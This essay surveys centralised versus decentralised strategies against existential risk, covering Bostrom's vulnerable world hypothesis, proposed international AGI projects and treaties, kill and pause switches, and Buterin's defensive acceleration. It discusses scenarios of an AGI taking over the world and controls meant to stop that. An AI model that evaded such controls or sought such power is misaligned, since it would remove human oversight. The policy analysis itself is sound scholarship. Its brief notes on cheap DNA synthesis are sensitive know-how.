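# Centralised and decentralised strategies for reducing existential risk from new technologies

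## What can be centralised, and why the choice matters

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who study such risks now worry mostly about human-made threats: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about who should do the work of prevention. Some favour a centralised strategy, in which a few people or bodies decide how to spend money, whom to persuade and who may use a technology. Others favour a decentralised strategy, which leaves those decisions to many independent people or bodies.

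### The risks in question

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserves the term for those that are both global and terminal. His definition covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The loss of potential must be permanent, so Bostrom counted a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as endurable disasters, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from them. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would presumably qualify as existential, even if it killed no one.

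*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this definition is needlessly strict and gives less weight to mass suffering that stops short of extinction. The definition also has a practical effect, because it influences who has a reason to support the work. Someone who cares about famine in the next decade may see little point in a campaign against extinction in the next century unless the campaign also covers famine.

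*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field (Beard and Torres, 2024), describes how nuclear weapons could cause a global catastrophe, as scientists worked out in the early 1980s. Burning cities would create firestorms that lift soot into the stratosphere. The soot would block sunlight, and harvests would fail around the world, including in countries that no warhead hit.

Bostrom feared a virus that combines high mortality with long latency, so that carriers feel well and keep travelling while they infect others. He pointed to an accident in Australia, where researchers modified the mousepox virus in the hope of making a contraceptive for pest control and instead got a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They then published the work. Johnson (2024), in *For the Good of the Globe*, explains that such work is getting easier because anyone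 can buy a benchtop DNA synthesiser online, a small gene by mail order cost 100 to 300 dollars in 2017, and journals publish research on how to make pathogens spread more easily.

In Bostrom's exaggerated but useful example, the builders of a machine far more intelligent than any human mistakenly give it a final goal that should only be a means. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss's study of lawyers who work on these risks, also lists less exotic dangers: AI could make instructions for biological weapons easier to get, cyber-attacks could wreck critical infrastructure, and machines could influence military decisions.

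Nobody has good data on how likely these catastrophes are. Bliss reports the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe from all causes. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the total below 1 per cent. Johnson cites an expert estimate of at most 1 in 1,000 for extinction by an artificial pandemic, about thirty times lower than Ord's figure, though Ord also counts permanent ruin that leaves survivors. The literature review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war and pandemics are bad enough to justify strong prevention, but that it is unclear whether either could plausibly kill everyone.

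Rankings of existential risks also change over time. In 2002 Bostrom tentatively ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in the form of tiny self-replicating robots, as the most likely way for humanity to go extinct. Beard and Torres think it unlikely that anyone will be able to build such robots in the next few decades. A strategy based entirely on the best list available in 2002 would therefore have devoted much of its effort to the wrong risk. This is some reason to have more than one group rank the risks, although more groups might just have produced more bad rankings.

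### Why markets and states supply too little protection

Protection against a global catastrophe is a global public good. *Global public goods and the global health agenda* explains the idea by contrast with a loaf of bread. Once one person has eaten the loaf, nobody else can, and the baker can withhold it from people who do not pay. With public security, one person's safety does not reduce anyone else's, and the supplier cannot exclude people who have not paid. A company that found a way to lower the risk of extinction would have trouble charging for it, because people who did not pay would also benefit. Markets therefore supply too little of such goods. Within a country, the state usually makes up the shortfall from taxes, but no comparable authority can tax states.

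Johnson describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a hypothetical example, if each dollar spent on watching for dangerous pathogens gave each of 185 states ten cents' worth of safety, the world would get $18.50 worth of safety per dollar. But the state that spent the dollar would get back only ten cents' worth for its own citizens, so a state that cared only about them would not spend it, whatever the other 184 did. More generally, if a dollar brings a benefit of *b* dollars to each of *N* states, the world gains whenever *Nb* is greater than 1, but a selfish state pays only when *b* itself is greater than 1.

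Johnson notes that a state may still gain by contributing when its contribution makes a large difference, or when the project needs only one more contributor. A very rich country might find that *b* exceeds 1 for itself alone, which would give it reason to act without waiting for others.

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty against developing and storing biological weapons, has 185 member states. Johnson reports that it has four permanent staff. They cannot check whether members comply or punish those that do not, and observers have found or suspected several violations.

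The remedy depends on the kind of good. Johnson calls the screening of mail-order DNA a "weakest-link" good, because if 184 countries screen orders and one does not, a would-be attacker can order from there. New antibiotics are closer to a "best-shot" good, where it makes sense to pool money and researchers in the country most likely to succeed. One could want a strong central body to make the last holdout screen its orders without wanting one to control the pooled money for antibiotics, or the reverse.

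Most of the people who would benefit from reducing existential risk do not exist yet. Beard and Torres cite a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another ten million years. These people cannot vote, pay or sue. Johnson adds that short election cycles may lead governments to neglect even their own citizens' future.

Whether the unborn should count for so much is disputed. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should make people happy but that morality is indifferent to whether we create more happy people. On that view, someone who never exists has lost nothing. But the argument from public goods does not depend on the figure of 500 trillion. In the example above, all 185 states counted only living citizens, and the money was still not provided. For those who count future people, the shortfall is larger.

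Bostrom also argued that societies learned to live with floods and epidemics by suffering through many of them, but cannot learn from extinction that way. He concluded that states must act before the first disaster, and that national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to take countermeasures. That conclusion leans towards central control. The public-goods argument by itself shows only that somebody has to coordinate, which could be done through a world authority, a treaty or a club of willing states.

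### Money, persuasion and control

The word "centralised" runs together three choices that are best kept apart.

Funding, advocacy and control of the technology can each be more or less centralised. A field may have many donors or a dominant funder, meaning a donor so large that most grantees could not replace its money if it left. An insider strategy seeks change by persuading experts, officials and company leaders directly, with little public campaigning, while mass mobilisation means organising many people to vote, protest, boycott or lobby. Control of the technology may rest with a single authority, a handful of states, or many laboratories, firms and governments that each look after their own defences.

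A billionaire might pay organisers in two hundred towns to recruit neighbours and petition their representatives. The funding would be centralised, but the persuasion would be decentralised. The source of the money would not determine whether the groups demanded centralised control, such as a world agency, or a decentralised measure, such as a well-stocked shelter in every town.

A mass movement could campaign for centralised control, and Einstein provides a partial example. In 1948 he told a congress of intellectuals that humanity would be safe from nuclear weapons only if "a supra-national organization has alone the authority to possess these weapons", as Beard and Torres recount. He argued publicly for this most centralised form of control. He belonged to a circle of worried scientists and did not lead a mass movement, but such a movement could have made the same demand. Conversely, a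 few well-placed advisers could quietly persuade a government to disperse its food stores and power supplies, so that no single failure would take them all out.

Control can also be partly centralised and partly decentralised. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which parts of the world would best withstand various global catastrophes, finds that decentralisation helps against single points of failure in trade or food supply, and that international agreements on preparation and response are also needed.

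People often argue about these separate choices as if they were one, probably because they have tended to occur together in the field's history. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the effort against extreme AI risks as an elite-led project with close ties to major donors. Its members treated AI as a technical problem, and one that most people rank well below other issues, whereas campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented theirs early on as social problems. Someone who dislikes the donors may then distrust the experts they pay and any regulation those experts propose.

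This is a mistake, or at least a shortcut. If a dominant funder turned out to make researchers timid, that would be a good reason to look for more funders, but it would hardly help us decide whether a single agency should license work on dangerous viruses.

### From a few philosophers to a profession

Scientists were warning about catastrophic risks from technology long before existential risk studies became a field. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and Sagan wrote about nuclear winter in a popular magazine before his paper on it appeared in *Science*. Beard and Torres date the field itself to Bostrom's 2002 article and describe three overlapping waves since then.

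The first drew on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. It was based at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Beard and Torres date both institutes to 2005, while Campos and Schiff date them to 2003 and 2000 respectively. A small group of private donors funded the work. Yudkowsky's lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and that Thiel then became its first investor.

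Substantial funding came with the second wave, after 2009, from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The movement supported existing institutes and helped to found new ones, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Bliss mentions dozens of non-profit organisations.

Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy brought about the third wave. They ask what makes societies fragile, whereas earlier writers mostly traced single causes, and they don't share one ethical theory. Beard and Torres belong to this wave, so they are not neutral critics of the other two, but some of their criticisms are hard to dismiss. They describe a field that was still overwhelmingly white, male and concentrated at a few rich universities around 2020, and they suspect that some researchers withheld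 criticism for fear of losing funding. The field reached a wide public audience only later, as generative AI spread.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about which errors are worse. If one careless laboratory can destroy humanity, letting every laboratory decide for itself looks reckless, especially since, as Bostrom points out, nobody gets a second try. But an authority strong enough to stop every laboratory could also impose its own mistakes on everyone. If it became a tyranny that nobody could remove, that would itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Both camps can therefore appeal to irreversibility, but one has in mind a laboratory's fatal mistake and the other a permanent tyranny.

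They also disagree on whether public pressure works. Bliss cites an April 2023 poll in which 46 per cent of adult US citizens were somewhat or very concerned that AI would end the human race. But another of Bliss's interviewees said that lawmakers who hear about such risks often ask how they can think about them with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". This suggests that public concern does not readily translate into political attention. Johnson is fairly hopeful and cites evidence that moral arguments can change how people intend to vote, though changing voting intentions is still far from securing a treaty.

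Another worry is that breadth distorts the goal. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher whom Beard and Torres place in the third wave, wants the field to take up slow and messy dangers such as topsoil erosion, overfishing and mass unemployment. Her list would bring in allies, and people who think catastrophe grows out of fragile societies will find it more accurate than the old one. But those who expect a virus or an AI system to cause the catastrophe will see the list as the start of mission drift, in which the goals of a movement's members or allies gradually replace its original goal.

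The choice also depends on how much time there is. A broad coalition may take many years to build, so if the dangerous technology is only a few years off, the people who matter are those who can already get a meeting with a minister. If it is decades off, the ministers will have changed several times, and a strategy that relied on knowing them may have little influence left.

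## The case for central control of dangerous technologies

In 2002 Bostrom argued that states must act before the first disaster, because extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) sets out how much power that might take. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, which Bostrom puts down to luck. People cannot un-invent things, so if the urn holds a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

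Bostrom illustrates a black ball by rewriting the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the US government closed every physics department, some of the expelled students would guess the reason. Somebody who thought the ban did more harm than good might then publish the secret. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its value tends to take it. After a few cities were destroyed,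 governments might confiscate glass and batteries and raid homes, but they would never find all the glass.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point have a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

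That condition, which roughly describes the world today, has three parts. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to reliably prevent individuals or small groups from acting illegally, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with one another, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

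"Devastation" has a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. It covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still doubt that any technology threatens extinction. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks confidence that it is false would be unreasonable.

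### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom calls the Szilard story "easy nukes" and uses it to illustrate a Type-1 vulnerability, which is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could spend that year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

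In other cases the danger comes from normal governments with bad incentives (Type-2a). By the mid-1960s each superpower could be fairly sure of being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and missile submarines made this more certain because an enemy was very unlikely to find them all at once. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would suffer relatively little damage, or might believe it would, and mutual fear could start a war that neither side wanted. He thinks a race to build superintelligent AI could have a similar structure. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take a bigger risk.

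A Type-2b vulnerability needs no powerful actor. Typical projections put warming by 2100 at 3 to 4.5 degrees if nobody does much about emissions. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, warming might reach 15 or 20 degrees. No single driver or farmer would do noticeable harm, but each would have a reason to keep emitting, and together they could wreck civilisation.

The remaining kind, Type-0, is bad luck, where even sensible and well-coordinated people would have gone ahead. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. But in 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom's clearest example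 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists think the chance is negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake.

### What could make such a world safe

Bostrom considers four responses: restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals far more effectively, or govern states far more effectively.

He rejects a halt to all invention as unrealistic, and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He instead proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. He would, for example, discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for bombs being easier to build. But if the protective technology is much harder to develop than the destructive one,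 this strategy only delays the danger.

Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this sort of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take for a new technology to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the number needed could be anything from one to 100,000, with each of the five tenfold steps equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by about 0.3 of one step, which is 6 per cent of the range. Changing motives would help more in the first-strike case, where making a few governments more peaceable might be enough.

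That leaves policing and global governance. For policing, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", which he describes in deliberately Orwellian terms. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

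Such a system would not stop a government that wanted to strike first. That would require a body that can order states to dismantle their weapons and can inspect them as intrusively as necessary. An easily made pandemic germ might require both the system and this body, since a single state that refused to police its citizens would leave everyone exposed. DNA screening has the same weakest-link problem but requires far less intrusive policing.

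Central control looks much less useful against accidental catastrophes. A world authority that wrongly believed an experiment to be safe would approve it, and there might be no independent laboratory left to object. Bostrom notes that leaders with total surveillance might be either more or less prone to such foolish decisions. He claims only that preventive policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities.

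His case for these powers is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he does not say whether it outweighs the case against them. His argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes between states where failure would devastate civilisation, not strong government in general. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely watched firms supply DNA to order so that not everyone can buy a synthesiser.

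Bostrom doubts that there would be time to respond if we waited until a particular black ball came into view. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but authorities might have only days or hours to act if a blogger explained how to misuse a recent paper. Even a long warning might not be enough, since the superpowers agreed for decades that nuclear war was a real danger and disarmed only in part.

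In *Planet in Peril*, Bess (2022) agrees that nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, AI and fossil fuels create planet-wide dangers that need global solutions, but he expects a system of global governance to grow gradually over the next century. His precedent is Western Europe, where countries that had fought a ruinous war signed the Maastricht Treaty four decades later. Because new vulnerabilities could arise much sooner than global governance, Bess also wants interim measures to gain time.

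### Whether defences can catch up

The urn is a poor model if it treats each draw as independent, because inventions can make one another safer. An engineered virus is a much smaller threat to a society with fast, cheap vaccines and good masks. If most dangerous technologies have some antidote, it might be better for more people to draw from the urn, and to draw faster. For example, if an urn holds only a black ball and its antidote, someone who draws one ball at a time has an even chance of getting the black ball first, with no defence against it. Drawing both at once avoids that risk by supplying the antidote along with the black ball.

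Bostrom has already allowed for part of this objection. He describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. The vulnerability in the Szilard story would close once people could affordably stop nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage. He also suggests a better urn, in which elastic bands connect some of the balls, so that pulling on one drags others along. His hypothesis is also worded in terms of a set of capabilities, which must include whatever defences people have by then. If defences always arrive in time, the hypothesis is false. The objection is therefore best understood as a reason to think the hypothesis less probable, which would weaken the case for central control in proportion.

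It is hard to say how much less probable, because there is no sample of black balls from which to estimate how often an antidote exists or how long it takes to spread. The two-ball example assumes that an antidote works as soon as somebody invents it, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people, while a pathogen needs only one release. Bostrom adds that some technologies, perhaps including nuclear weapons, may have no adequate defence, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable. On the other hand, a clumsy regulator could easily hold back the antidote along with the dangerous technology, since both often depend on the same laboratory methods.

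### Tyranny as a cost

Bostrom accepts that the powers he describes could help despots put down rebellions, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He thinks these dangers should be weighed against the benefits, which might also include less crime and fewer wars, but he does not weigh them himself.

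One compromise would be to build the surveillance system but leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch the system fully on. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring the consent of several independent parties before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. A careful system built in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny if it prevented a worse one from being built in a panic, although its builders would have a motive to believe this. Bostrom thinks that even an overall increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

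This comparison is awkward because humanity could recover from many of the disasters that count as devastation, but not from a permanent tyranny. Someone who cares mainly about the very long term might reasonably refuse to risk a permanent tyranny to prevent a disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity.

### A single project for advanced AI

Supporters of central control have designed detailed institutions for AI. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Its model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Under the proposal, other countries would have real influence over a few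 major decisions, and the United States would run the rest.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later. Votes would be allocated according to investment. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could settle everyday matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what principles it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision but not pass one alone.

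The project would monitor large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Members would need its approval for any run using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Overseers would check that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project that respected the limit and did not attack members would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose these benefits and be shut out of AI-related trade.

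Forethought also plans for a breach by the United States. Half the computing centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, though these might not work on a centre occupied by American soldiers. The project would also, if technically feasible, encrypt its models and divide them among the founding members, so that nobody could use a model unless two-thirds of the founding members agreed.

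The national alternative is a project run by the US government alone. Forethought expects it would be less bureaucratic and might keep secrets better, but it would lack the checks that partner countries could place on a US leader who wanted to use AGI to become a dictator. Forethought discusses this option only for comparison and does not propose rules for monitoring or punishment under it.

Either project would still build AGI. The international one might build it sooner, since it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The purpose is to gain a lead big enough that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. This relies on people who have just raced to get ahead choosing to slow down, and on rivals tolerating the lead in the meantime.

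*Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first AGI project might well evolve into a world government, which would make its founding rules unusually important. It favours a coalition of democracies under an interim agreement with a time limit. The plan in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* follows this advice and requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought holds all this tentatively, and its Intelsat paper does not claim that a multilateral project is the right approach.

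### A treaty to stop before the threshold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks nobody should build superintelligence yet, even in a joint project. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that states halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system share human values, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

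Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would have to decide unanimously. A technical body under it would track chips, inspect facilities and update the limits. The body's director-general could change key thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³. The 10²⁴ limit is a thousandth of the Intelsat plan's threshold, and some existing models already exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. To enforce the limits, states would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's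 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. The technical body would also monitor the factories that make the chips.

More controversially, the treaty would restrict research. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling about threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer need anyone's approval. Without such limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would rather interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

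A state suspected of a breach would have five days to answer an inquiry. If the council confirmed the violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would authorise cyber-attacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence, and the council would review whether the force was necessary and proportionate. Because the council must decide unanimously, the United States and China could presumably each veto a finding against itself. The treaty would therefore also require both to monitor each other with their own intelligence services.

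Scher and colleagues argue that defences may not catch up as they have with other technologies, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may stay cheap and very hard to defend against. Even if defences eventually catch up, there may be a dangerous interval first. For example, AI might become good enough to attack power grids and water systems before anyone has used AI to secure them all. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence makes this slow antidote problem worse because it could produce new classes of weapon.

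They also admit that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. Like Bostrom, they treat this as a drawback, but they compare it with the possibility that a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, in which case between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This part of their argument assumes that somebody works out how to control the machine, which they think unlikely. If nobody does, their case rests on the risk of extinction.

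In mid-2025, by their own account, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign the treaty. MIRI therefore suggests working up to it in stages. The two governments would begin with a joint pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify. However, the longer the talks take, the more chips there will be to find and the less computation a dangerous model will need.

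## The case for distributed defence and several centres of authority

Bostrom weighs the possible abuse of central power against the benefits of control. Other writers consider such abuse one of the main dangers. They would strengthen defences against attack throughout society and divide authority among bodies that can check one another, so that safety depends less on whether any one authority can be trusted.

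Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and takes his examples from Covid. Several major governments paid for research that made viruses more dangerous, and such research may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Compulsory vaccination and distancing caused a political backlash that could last for decades. The origin of Covid remains uncertain, so the charge against the funders may be false. The WHO's mistake is a better example, because many countries relied on the same authority and it could mislead them all at once.

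Buterin also thinks that militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. If so, a national regulator might control every developer except the most dangerous one. A treaty like MIRI's would at least formally bind governments.

### Secure computers first

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), looked for decentralised ways to reduce the risks from cyber-attacks, advanced nanotechnology and AGI. They begin with computer security because their other proposals would run on computers. For example, anyone who broke into a network of sensors monitoring laboratories for weapons work could disable the sensors or use them to spy on everybody. AGI makes the problem worse because, even if the first AGI stays contained, they expect the knowledge of how to build one to spread and other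 people to release theirs. After that, only the defences of other systems would limit what an AGI could do, and those defences would be no stronger than the computers they run on.

Many of the necessary techniques are old. Since the 1960s and 1970s, computer scientists have known how to give each program only the permissions it needs, so that a flaw in one program does not expose the whole machine. But a software industry worth trillions of dollars has already built its systems in other ways. A small company has little reason to rebuild, since attackers prefer bigger targets, and by the time it is big enough to attract them, it can afford to manage the damage without fixing the cause. Peterson and colleagues doubt that even a disaster would change this, because frightened managers would probably spend more on whatever already counted as best practice.

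They would instead let secure systems grow inside the existing ones and gradually replace them, as building codes require owners to add earthquake protection when they renovate. Their best example in 2017 was seL4, the core of an operating system, which had been mathematically proved secure and had withstood a simulated attack. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers describe. They wanted to start with the American power grid. Lloyd's, the insurance market, had estimated that a cyber-attack on the grid could do up to $1 trillion of damage.

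Secure computers could support a more private kind of surveillance, in which software processes sensor recordings and shows them to a human only if they meet criteria that everyone agreed on beforehand. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a programme called ThinThread that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link them to a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections. This precedent suggests that such monitoring is feasible, but also that a central agency may drop the safeguards if nobody can stop it. Peterson and colleagues therefore want the designs to be open and the watchers to monitor one another.

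In their most ambitious version, an "active shield" would detect attacks by tiny machines, respond physically, and disable any of its own watchers that malfunctioned. All countries would switch it on together. But engineers could probably design such machines long before they could build them, so each country might fear that a rival would finish first and attack, which would give it a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues admit that they have no simple answer to this. The finished shield would also have what they call an effective monopoly of force. No single government would command it, but the whole world would depend on one design, and any flaw in that design could be present everywhere at once.

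Peterson and colleagues also want there to be many AGIs. In Bostrom's scenario, the first AGI takes over the world before anyone can respond, so its builders must give it exactly the right goal. Peterson and colleagues reply that people who could reliably do this could also prevent it from taking over, and should then give many parties AGIs of their own. These AGIs would pursue different goals and keep one another in check, as companies and governments do now. Nobody would then have to decide what humanity ultimately wants before AGI arrived.

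This argument is a good reply to anyone who hopes to build a benevolent ruler. It does not help if nobody can control AGIs at all, because many AGIs could balance one another's power and still leave no place for people.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin applies a similar preference to technology in general. He first set out his view in "My techno-optimism", an essay answering a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He calls the idea d/acc, short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Like Bostrom, he would develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, but he adds that the protection must not depend on giving central authorities more power.

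He looks for such technologies in four areas:

- **Physical defence:** solar panels and batteries, for example, can keep a town running when the grid fails.
- **Biological defence:** this includes clean indoor air, quick tests, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions.
- **Cyber-defence:** engineers can run programs in sealed compartments and prove mathematically that important code does what it should.
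- **Defence against deception:** Buterin likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and Community Notes, a system through which social media users add corrections to misleading posts.

Buterin thinks the ease of defence also affects politics. Where people can defend themselves easily, as in mountainous Switzerland, free and decentralised government has a better chance of surviving. Where attack is easier, he expects a period of general conflict that ends with the strongest party ruling everyone. If he is right, better defences would also remove part of the reason for wanting a world authority.

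His most detailed example is an imaginary pandemic in 2042, caused by a virus that, twenty years earlier, might have been five times worse than Covid. Most buildings already filter and ventilate their air. People carry pocket air testers, which can detect the new virus within a day of it being identified. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Two months later the outbreak is over, and no government has had to order a lockdown.

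The measures in this scenario multiply one another's effect. Suppose that each infected person would otherwise infect six others. If clean air prevents two-thirds of those infections, the number falls to two. If masks and staying at home prevent 60 per cent of the remainder, it falls to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out because each case produces less than one new case on average. Without the filters, each person would still infect 2.4 others and the virus would keep spreading. These numbers are illustrative. Real filters might do much less, and they would hardly help against a germ that spread through water.

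Filters help even if nobody knows which airborne virus is coming or who released it. Unlike DNA screening, they still help if one country refuses to take part. But they are partly a public good, because a restaurant owner who cleans the air pays the full cost, while many of the people this saves from infection will never eat there. Buterin acknowledges that avoiding central points of control makes many of these projects harder to run as businesses, and he has spent years working on ways for large numbers of people to fund them jointly.

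The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that building all these defences might take half a century, whereas AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. Buterin's first answer is legal liability. Users of an AI system would pay for the harm it caused, and so would the companies that built or offered it, since some users could never afford the bill. He would also consider holding people liable if an AI hacked into their equipment and used it to do catastrophic harm. A company could then no longer ignore its insecure software because the company was small, which would address the weak incentives that Peterson and colleagues describe.

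If liability were not enough, he would accept a pause switch. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could exempt a friendly army. The switch would be designed to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

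The switch is a narrow form of central control. The three bodies could not use it to watch anyone or to favour one developer over another. But because all three would have to sign, any one of them could halt every large AI data centre in the world by refusing. Buterin regards both liability and the switch as stopgaps, since he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will run on a laptop in about five years.

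### Several centres of authority

Some decisions bind many people, however good their private defences are. In her work on global environmental change, the political economist Elinor Ostrom argued for polycentric governance, in which several overlapping centres of authority make the rules and none commands all the others. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) summarise the case for it in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. Local and regional bodies can act without waiting for a global agreement, and they can try different policies and copy those that succeed. Supporters also consider such systems more creative and legitimate than centrally coordinated ones.

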